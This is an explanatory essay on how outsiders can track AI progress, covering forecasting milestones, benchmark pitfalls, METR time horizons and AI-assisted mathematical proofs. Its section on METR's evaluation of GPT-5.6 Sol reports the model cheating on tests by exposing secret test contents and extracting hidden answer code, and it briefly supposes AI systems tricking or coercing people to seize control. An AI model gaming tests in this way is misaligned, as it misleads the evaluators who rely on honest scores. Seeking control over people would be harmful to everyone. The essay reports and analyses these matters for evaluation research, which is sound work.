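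Next, the experts draw a causal map. Each milestone is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes further progress on B possible. The experts can draw the map together, or draw separate maps and merge them through discussion, voting if they can't agree. Arguing over the arrows makes people state assumptions they normally keep to themselves.

The last step is to look for canaries on the map. A canary is a node with many outgoing arrows or a bottleneck, meaning a node that every route to something important passes through.

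Cremer and Whittlestone use election manipulation as an example. Researchers would interview people who run online influence campaigns and ask what holds them back. They might say that voters stop replying once they realize they are talking to a bot. Specialists in language technology and in how children and animals acquire language would then map the abilities that a more convincing bot would need.

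They carried out more of the method for high-level machine intelligence, by which they meant AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures that matter for economically relevant tasks. Cremer had already interviewed 25 experts from computer science, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields about the main limitations of machine learning. The two researchers then drew the map themselves, without the group of experts that their method calls for, and found three candidate canaries:

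- **Separable representations.** The system represents the parts of a situation separately, so that it can recombine them. Someone who understands "the dog chased the cat" can put any other two animals in their places. Cremer and Whittlestone thought that grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory all depended on this.
- **Flexible memory.** The system stores what it learns, reuses it in new settings, and revises old interpretations when new information arrives.
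- **Positing unobservables.** The system can use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

They called the map "far from definitive", and later progress supports that caveat. Language models now write grammatical prose and solve Olympiad problems, two abilities that the map showed as depending on separable representations. Either the models acquired such representations without anyone announcing it, or the map was wrong about that dependence. Outsiders can't tell which, because this canary is a property of a system's internal workings and has no agreed test.

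Flexible memory has held up better as a milestone. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, listed learning on the job and flexible long-term memory among the abilities in which AI agents still lagged behind people. In 2023, Second Thoughts had also named memory as one of four missing abilities. Cotra and Second Thoughts reached the same conclusion by different routes, though they may well have read each other's work.

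Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged other problems with their method. They would accept some false alarms to avoid missing a real warning. The method also assumes a delay between a canary's collapse and the development it warns of, and that delay may be very short. A good map of what AI needs next could help developers make progress faster. Nobody will know how accurate such maps are until someone makes several and checks them against later progress.

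### Scoring a question by how much its answer matters

A causal map does not show how much a milestone should change a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried to measure this in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They asked each person which events in the coming years would most change their view of the danger from AI, and then what would matter next if such an event did or didn't happen. The answers form a tree, with a new question on each branch.

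The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely the event in each question was, and how likely AI would be to cause human extinction by 2100 if the event happened and if it didn't. Anyone can use those three numbers to calculate how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

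The simplest score of this kind is the average distance that a forecast would move. For the easy Milestone A and the hard Milestone B, it works out as follows:

| | Chance of being reached | Forecast if reached | Forecast if missed | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy milestone | 69% | 39% | 10% | 12.6 points |
| Hard milestone | 11% | 81% | 24% | 11.3 points |

By this measure the two are about equally worth watching, though a score that gives extra weight to large movements would favor the hard one. Either way, an event that would be astonishing but is very unlikely makes a poor question, because the answer will almost certainly be no and will change little.

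The nine-fold difference shows that eight people considered popular questions a poor guide to what matters, but they may not be right to change their views as much as they said they would. The outcome they considered was also extinction, and a question that is informative about extinction may be much less informative about when AI will transform the economy.

### Removing the humans

Cotra defines milestones by consequences. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she asks what would happen to output in some part of the economy if people could no longer work in it. In farming it would fall by 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters do a great deal, but without people they would stand in the fields while everyone starved, just as everyone would have starved in the year 1000. Cotra says the same has always been true of every major sector. She names three thresholds that would change this:

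- **Adequacy** is the first point at which the loss is less than 100%. Machines can just barely produce something without people, however slowly.
- **Parity** is the first point at which taking away the AI systems would slow the sector more than taking away all the people.
- **Supremacy** is the first point at which taking away the people would increase output.

In chess, AI has passed the milestone of supremacy. A person teamed with a chess program can still draw against another program, but only by deferring to their own program on every move, so the person adds expense without improving play.

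Parity doesn't mean that machines do half the work, because people and machines depend on each other and the losses from removing each can add up to far more than 100%. Without machines, farm yields would probably fall by well over 90%. Without farmers, they would fall by 100%, so farming hasn't even reached adequacy by Cotra's test.

She cares most about two sectors, AI research and AI production, because she expects them to set the pace for the rest. AI production covers the chips, chip factories, factory equipment and power stations that AI systems need. She thinks that at parity in research, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, and supremacy would follow quickly. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, which would help them take over production as well.

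Cotra's dates depend heavily on the threshold she chooses. She had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She now places that point somewhat beyond parity. When a forecast is only a few years out, she says, changing the definition can easily double or triple the wait.

### A population of AI systems that needs nobody

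Cotra's other milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, is similar to adequacy in production. It is a set of AI systems and supporting machinery that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She proposed it because people kept arguing about whether "AGI" already existed. The policy writer Dean Ball had said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed because the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit, but she thought the argument was uninteresting.

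Self-sufficiency is much harder to claim by mistake. Cotra explains that the systems would first have to keep themselves running, which means repairing power stations, buildings and chips as they wear out. They could make some extra copies of themselves by improving their own code. But to keep growing, they would have to mine quartz, refine it into silicon, print chips, build data centers and find new sources of energy. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years.

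She also chose it because it marks a condition for one of the worst outcomes. AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. Waiting until then to prepare would be unsafe, because AI systems might seize control earlier by tricking or coercing people into doing the physical work for them.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon it could happen. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, puts his median at 50 years, and sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. His doubts come from years of reporting on robots. He visited a company whose robots delivered lunch along university sidewalks, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere, and as far as he knew, the reason wasn't a missing breakthrough.

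Lee thinks that robot hands are nowhere near as good as human ones, and that durability matters even more, because a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts while a prototype robot needs repairs after a few days. Even after someone builds a robot with every human physical ability, he expects another 10 to 20 years before there are hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones.

He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on that work by then because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. She suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does. If so, rapid progress in software could suddenly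 make existing robots useful.

Lee and Cotra mostly agree about what to watch. Lee would change his mind if the number of humanoid robots rose quickly while they became cheap and easy to repair, even if their hands stayed clumsy. Cotra would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics made no progress for the next couple of years. They disagree about specialized machines. Lee expects companies to use them to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and hire a person for the rest, so he would not count that as progress toward self-sufficiency. Cotra would count it because it reduces the number of people that AI systems depend on. She guesses that this number is now in the tens of millions, and wants somebody to map the whole supply chain and track it.

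### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who expect AI to spread much as earlier technologies did. In the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary, they deny that AGI is a clear or actionable threshold. They argued this in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology after OpenAI released its o3 model and several commentators declared it a kind of AGI.

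"AGI Is Not a Milestone" compares AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a clear milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had worked and its effects were immediate. The essay predicts that AGI's arrival will be open to doubt and that its effects will not be immediate. Some commentators said that OpenAI's o3 model was AGI. If they were right, AGI had arrived without giving businesses a reason to do anything differently.

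Their main reason is diffusion, the slow process by which people adopt a technology. Companies have to turn a model into products, workers have to learn to use them, organizations have to change how they operate, and governments have to write rules. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. The Industrial Revolution was extraordinary because its growth lasted, but even then growth averaged less than 3% a year.

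They also find a flaw in every kind of definition of AGI. OpenAI's definition, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world and can't be tested in a laboratory. For instance, an AI system can't do all of a medical researcher's job if society doesn't let it run large experiments on people. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to test, and those based on test scores encourage companies to aim for the scores. They therefore argue that people will be able to identify a system as AGI only in retrospect, after seeing what it led to.

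This is a convincing argument against reacting to a company's announcement that it has built AGI, but a less convincing one against milestones in general. A milestone can be evidence without causing anything or marking a sudden change. Christiano could use Olympiad gold to adjust his forecast even though it changed almost nothing in the economy. Cotra's thresholds already account for diffusion, since AI systems can't be self-sufficient until people have put them to work throughout the supply chain.

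Cotra replies directly in a footnote about which industry would adopt AI first. She is skeptical that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI systems have the necessary abilities. The industry is lightly regulated and enthusiastic about new technology, and its companies are already trying to automate their own research as fast as they can. If a supplier moves too slowly, an AI company can try to do that work itself.

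Narayanan and Kapoor respond that AI research has its own bottlenecks, such as the cost of computing power and the time needed to collect real-world data. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan told Cotra that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organizations, and that this limits how fast it can improve. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI developers can teach their systems what they need to know without waiting for others to adopt them. If they can, AI research and chip production could advance quickly while hospitals and law firms change slowly.

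Software is the best place to look for early evidence. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* divides the spread of AI into four stages, which are better models, useful products, early adoption, and finally a restructuring of the work. Programmers took a few years, not decades, to move from language models to coding agents and from casual experiments to more disciplined use. But programmers build their own tools and can test the results easily, so their experience may be weak evidence about other professions.

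*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* makes a different criticism. It describes an interview in which Narayanan imagined company leaders handing most of their big decisions to AI. A system that could make those decisions would be close to AGI on most definitions. If that is the slow scenario, the two camps may disagree less about how capable AI will become than about how quickly it will matter. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that they could be wrong about AI rapidly improving itself, and they want early warning systems for it, which amounts to asking for a milestone other than AGI.

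### What makes a milestone useful

A useful milestone needs wording that makes it clear whether it has been met. Second Thoughts uses Racter, a program that "wrote" a book published in 1984, to show how a loosely worded first can be met in a way that proves nothing. Nobody would have published the book if a person had written it. Real work is harder to fake, but it can change while people are measuring it. Suppose the milestone is the share of open requests on public software projects that AI can complete. As AI improves, it completes the easy requests and they disappear from the list, so the share stays near zero however good the AI gets. The essay's author thought only two of its proposed milestones met every requirement. One was acing the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and the other was doing the laundry in a stranger's house.

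A useful milestone should also arrive early enough to leave time to act. AI doctors may come too late for that, and self-sufficient AI is even more likely to. Job losses also tend to come late, because regulation and ordinary friction delay the use of systems that are already good enough. Early signs are usually weaker, so an outsider may need several from different areas.

A milestone also needs diagnostic power, meaning a likelihood ratio well away from 1. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, the author raises the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, after seeing AI complete very large programming projects whose results are easy to check. That implies a likelihood ratio of a little over 2, about the same as Christiano's for Olympiad gold. An outsider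 might have been more impressed by the medal, since fewer people hear about software projects.

Finally, a milestone has to be visible to people outside the companies. The number and price of humanoid robots, for example, will be fairly easy to follow. Some milestones can be personal. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher gave AI systems tasks from his own work, including rebuilding the web interface of an economic model with more than forty parameters, and counted a task as done only if he would want to use the result. Anyone with a desk job can repeat this test with their own tasks every few months.

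Adequacy in AI research, the point at which AI systems could make at least slight progress without humans, may be the hardest milestone to see. Cotra thinks it is very close and wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it has already passed. To detect it, a company would have to stop all its researchers from working and leave tens of thousands of AI agents to carry on alone, perhaps for years, writing terrible code and making little progress. As Planned Obsolescence points out, nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could barely do it. By the time a company finds it worth trying, the systems will probably have been adequate for a while.

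## Benchmarks and the length of tasks AI can complete

Most of the numbers in public arguments about AI progress come from benchmarks. Developers run a model on a fixed set of tasks, a program usually marks the answers, and the score is the percentage the model got right. Because every new model can take the same test, an outsider can follow progress month by month instead of waiting for a milestone. But a score can change for reasons that have little to do with ability.

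### What goes into a score

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming, has 500 problems from public software projects. Each is a bug report or feature request that a programmer later resolved. The AI system gets the report or request and the code as it was before the programmer's change, and has to write its own solution. It earns credit only if its code passes hidden tests.

OpenAI audited this benchmark in February 2026 and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well. The company found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which researchers call contamination. Contamination lets a model reproduce a fix from memory instead of working it out, and it is hard to avoid here because the original fixes are public and models are trained on public code.

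Many of the hidden tests were also faulty. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved everything correctly might score only 84%. Contamination makes this worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a faulty test that would reject other correct solutions, so near the top of the scale a higher score may reflect memory more than programming ability.

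### One model, two scores

A language model can't take most tests by itself. It needs other software, which developers call a harness, to give it each task, carry out the actions it chooses, and control how much of its earlier work it can access.

The harness made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Both scores were published on the same day.

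With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, so Astra could reuse earlier work. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the setting that produced the 99.9% score, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness, so changing the harness added 45 points.

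Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading, but many reports did this. They set Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that the site's own launch coverage had made this comparison, and gave the like-for-like figures as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a huge improvement.

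ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI even after it scored 99.9%. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real problems lack. The foundation had also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the score.

### How fast a hard test becomes an easy one

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI designed to challenge AI for a long time. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

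The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch had published a corrected edition in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. The corrections can't explain much of the rise from 5% to 98%. Faulty problems can lower a score, but if Tier 4 had about the same share of errors as the rest, a model that solved every sound problem would still have scored more than half on the original set.

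Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. No leading model scored above 1% when ARC Prize released it in March 2026. Gains this fast are evidence about the rate of progress, but they don't show that AI has mastered mathematics. The FrontierMath problems have known answers that a program can check, whereas unsolved research problems have no known answers.

### Combining many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can compare models even after individual tests have saturated. A statistical procedure estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together by finding the values that best fit all the scores. It can compare two models that never took the same test by using the scores of other models that took both models' tests. An easy test that every new model passes does little to distinguish the best ones, so estimates at the top of the scale depend mostly on the harder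 tests.

Epoch gives GPT-4 (March 2023) a score of about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. Scores rose by about 10 points a year between the first two models and 16 points a year between the last two.

Whether progress sped up that much depends on what a point on the index means. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a claim like this needs a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature. AI ability has no such scale. A small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. The index still has this problem because its points depend on which benchmarks it includes and on the assumptions of its statistical model.

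It is also unclear how general the speed-up is. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but these concentrate on programming and mathematics, subjects where a computer can check the answer and on which companies have deliberately trained models. Epoch found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test without external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier scores for comparison.

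### Measuring difficulty in hours

METR's time horizon has units that people already understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR estimates it in four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, while METR times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that keeps one very slow person from dominating. METR has to estimate the length of some tasks, especially long ones.
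2. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and a program scores the results.
3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. Using the logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from ten to twenty.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

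chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope)

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the chance of success is 1/2. The slope determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. If we take the 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours, the slope is 1, and the odds of success are the 50% horizon divided by the task length. The odds are then 4 to 1 (an 80% chance of success) for a 4-hour task and 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) for a 64-hour task.

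A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with two days of work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that unreliability is the main problem with today's AI. On the same curve, a 95% success rate corresponds to tasks of about 50 minutes and a 99% rate to tasks of about 10 minutes. These figures are rough because one badly written task can distort the curve near its end.

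An agent's reliability matters less when its work is easy to check. A programmer who can spot a failed attempt immediately can run the agent again. If checking takes as long as doing the job, an agent that fails on half its attempts may save no time.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

Suppose an outsider wants to know when AI will complete half of all tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Reaching 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings. At one doubling every four months, that would happen about 15 months after the release, in May 2027. At one every seven months, it would take about 27 months, until spring 2028.

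The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours.

| Starting horizon | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 4 months | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 20 | 35 |
| 12 hours | 15 | 27 |
| 66 hours | 5 | 9 |

If the 80% horizon stays at a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Mythos, reaching the same task length at an 80% success rate will take two more doublings, or another 8 to 14 months.

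The seven-month figure comes from data for 2019 to 2025, and more recent data suggest a figure closer to four. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimates of the length of tasks that individual models could complete also shifted, falling by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rising by 55% for GPT-5, even though the models themselves had not changed.

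*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the calculation by allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would shift the date for month-long tasks by about five months at the faster doubling time. It would be worse if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger programmers, because that could distort the trend as well. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

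Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. In results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This makes some of the early progress look less impressive. By METR's estimates, GPT-4 was near the bottom of the easy stretch in 2023, and the leading models were past it by early 2025. But the longest horizon then rose from about one hour to about five during 2025, through the harder stretch, without slowing. Fithian's result is a reason to distrust a straight line drawn through all the years, but it doesn't show that progress is about to stall.

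### When the model cheats

The case of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model's time horizon can depend heavily on the scoring rules. METR (2026) tested the model in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had run on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol hid code in a trial submission to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

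METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these estimates robust, because they depended too heavily on which attempts it identified as cheating and how it scored them. Discarding those attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond what the task set can measure. The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate.

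Counting the cheating as failure probably understates Sol's ability, since a model that finds a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task honestly, but counting it as success gives the model credit for a different skill. Neither rule can show whether Sol would have succeeded without the shortcut.

METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That judgment may well be right, but outsiders can't count it as fresh evidence for the trend, because it was partly based on the trend. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

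### Work that takes weeks

METR's tasks are too short to follow the trend much further. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that the task set had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so the tasks could do little to distinguish it from a better model. In January 2026, Cotra had expected the best model's time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, she expected it to exceed 100 hours, if it could be measured.

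She also doubted whether the concept would still make sense for longer work. Debugging one failing test takes an hour and is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the last. But a team can divide a month-long software project into parts, write down how they fit together, and work on them at the same time. If most long projects are bundles of tasks that each last a few weeks, an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to carry out a project of any size, with some agents managing the plan and others doing the tasks.

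Cotra doesn't expect this to work completely. Team members benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project so that none of them have to could take two months. A colleague of hers proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team instead of one person working alone. The two measures are nearly the same for METR's existing tasks, but they could soon diverge. If they do, the horizon measured by one person's working time could rise sharply without AI having become much better at work that can't be divided.

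Redwood Research describes another way long tasks can become easy. If an agent can write good tests for its own work, it can keep finding and correcting its mistakes, and a longer task mostly requires more rounds of correction. The author's agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects whose results were easy to check. On an AI research problem that called for good ideas, the same setup made progress worth only a few days to just over a week of work.

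So there isn't one horizon for AI. The author estimates that horizons on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas are about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, while those on ordinary tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter. For work that involves looking at a screen and clicking, Epoch AI reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have these:

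| Kind of work | Approximate 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Easily checked software that needs few new ideas | 240 hours |
| METR's tasks | 12 hours |
| Ordinary tasks inside AI companies | 4 to 6 hours |
| Using a computer by sight | 7 to 18 minutes |

The extrapolation to a working month may therefore give a date that is much too late for copying existing software and much too early for running an office. Time horizons for computer-use tasks have been growing at about the same rate as METR's main figures. A gap of 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings, which would take about two to four years if that rate continues.

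### Clean tasks and real jobs

METR lists ways in which its tasks are simpler than real work, and Witkin focuses on them in *Against the METR graph*. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for judgment. The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to save a scarce resource, and its mistakes seldom do much harm. Witkin also argues that METR drew its human testers from a small, biased sample of its peers. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since the graph still shows a steady trend on simple tasks, but his criticisms are a good reason not to read the hours as hours of somebody's job.

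Records from inside AI companies suggest that agents have much shorter time horizons on employees' real tasks than benchmark scores imply. METR warns on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some models, so analysts sometimes estimate a missing horizon from the model's ECI score. Among models METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with a rise of about five ECI points. From agents' performance on employees' real tasks, Naam calculated an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ECI-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

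Part of the gap comes from how long METR's human testers took. They were skilled, but an employee who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full tenfold difference still leaves a gap of three to four times. Staff may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Even so, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

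To avoid unrealistic tasks, OpenAI based its GDPval benchmark on real jobs across the American economy, with help from hundreds of experts. GPT-5.2 matched those experts soon after the benchmark appeared. Yet Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that the economic effects of AI remained muted, and concluded that GDPval was failing as an early indicator of automation. It attributed this to benchmarks needing tasks that are self-contained and easy to evaluate, which many tasks in real jobs are not.

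Epoch's researcher reported that moving a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site and the organization's website took him about two hours. One AI agent struggled to copy and paste the text, and another copied the main article but made up the footnotes. Agents have improved since then, but no one would have thought to include such a dull task in a difficult benchmark.

Parity on GDPval followed by little change in the economy could mean that the tasks were unrepresentative or that adoption was slow. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies may take years to reorganize around a system that can already do the tasks. Trials that give workers AI for their real tasks can help separate the two explanations.

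METR has begun to test judgment more directly. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which reports results on abilities that matter for AI research and development. The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when success was harder to define. They scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff found none of them useful.

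## Discoveries credited to AI and how specialists check them

Unlike a benchmark task, an unsolved problem has no answer key, so when a company announces that its AI has solved one, outsiders depend on specialists to check the claim. Some ways of checking are much more reliable than others.

In mathematics, the strongest check is a proof that a computer has verified step by step. Independent replication, in which other researchers get the same result, is usually the next best. Refereeing, in which a journal asks specialists to read a paper before publishing it, ranks third. A press statement is the weakest evidence because it gives outsiders nothing to check.

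### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Mathematicians writing an ordinary proof skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a Lean proof has to include every step, and the software rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. An AI system can therefore produce thousands of flawed arguments without misleading anyone, as long as people accept only proofs that pass.

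Proofs written in Lean can be very long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's solution to a well-known geometry problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the 18-page version could cite a deep earlier theorem that the Lean version had to prove from scratch.

Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, so people still have to check that this statement correctly expresses the famous problem. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "greater than 2" when translating it into Lean, an AI system could "disprove" the conjecture with the number 2, and Lean would accept the proof.

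The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how far the count of prime numbers can stray from the standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof developed with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, with no full human-readable version. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the organization that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis, and other programs then checked the proof. The certification was for the classical hypothesis, not the more general one that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

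James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, 2026). Some doubt remains because Lean surely has bugs, though Epoch expects them to let a false proof through extremely rarely.

Other mathematicians were unhappy with the result, whether or not it is correct. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. This matters a great deal in mathematics, where people want to know why something is true, but less to an outsider forecasting AI, since a correct proof is evidence of ability even if no one understands it yet.

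### When Lean can't settle the question

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean. If an AI system helps discover a drug, another laboratory has to repeat the experiments to check the result, and it can do so only if the first team shares its methods. Some mathematical proofs have a similar problem because they depend on large calculations. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper on the equations of fluid flow. Its proof relies on a numerical calculation that they had not yet released, so other specialists could not fully check it.

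Referees catch many errors, but they seldom repeat the work, and no referee could read 17 million lines in the usual way.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI told reporters on a call that its AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the same fluid equations. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, Stan (2026) contrasted this with Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had published Lean proofs of their own related results. OpenAI then published its proof with a Lean version, so anyone could check the mathematics without taking the company's word for it, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. An outsider who waited for the proof before judging the claim would have lost very little time.

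### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, a breakdown they call a singularity.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which it poses in four versions. Two ask for a proof that the flow always stays smooth, and two ask for a proof that it can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove both breakdown versions. In its proof, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force pushes it until a singularity forms, while the fluid's energy stays finite.

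The official wording allows the outside force. But according to *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026), many mathematicians consider the real problem to be the version without one, which Buckmaster and Alpöge addressed in November. "AI solves Navier–Stokes" was therefore a fair headline under the institute's wording, though some specialists would still say the main question was open.

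Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in OpenAI's result. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report, said that by December people had still not verified OpenAI's result as confidently as the Riemann proof.

### The rules for a Millennium Prize

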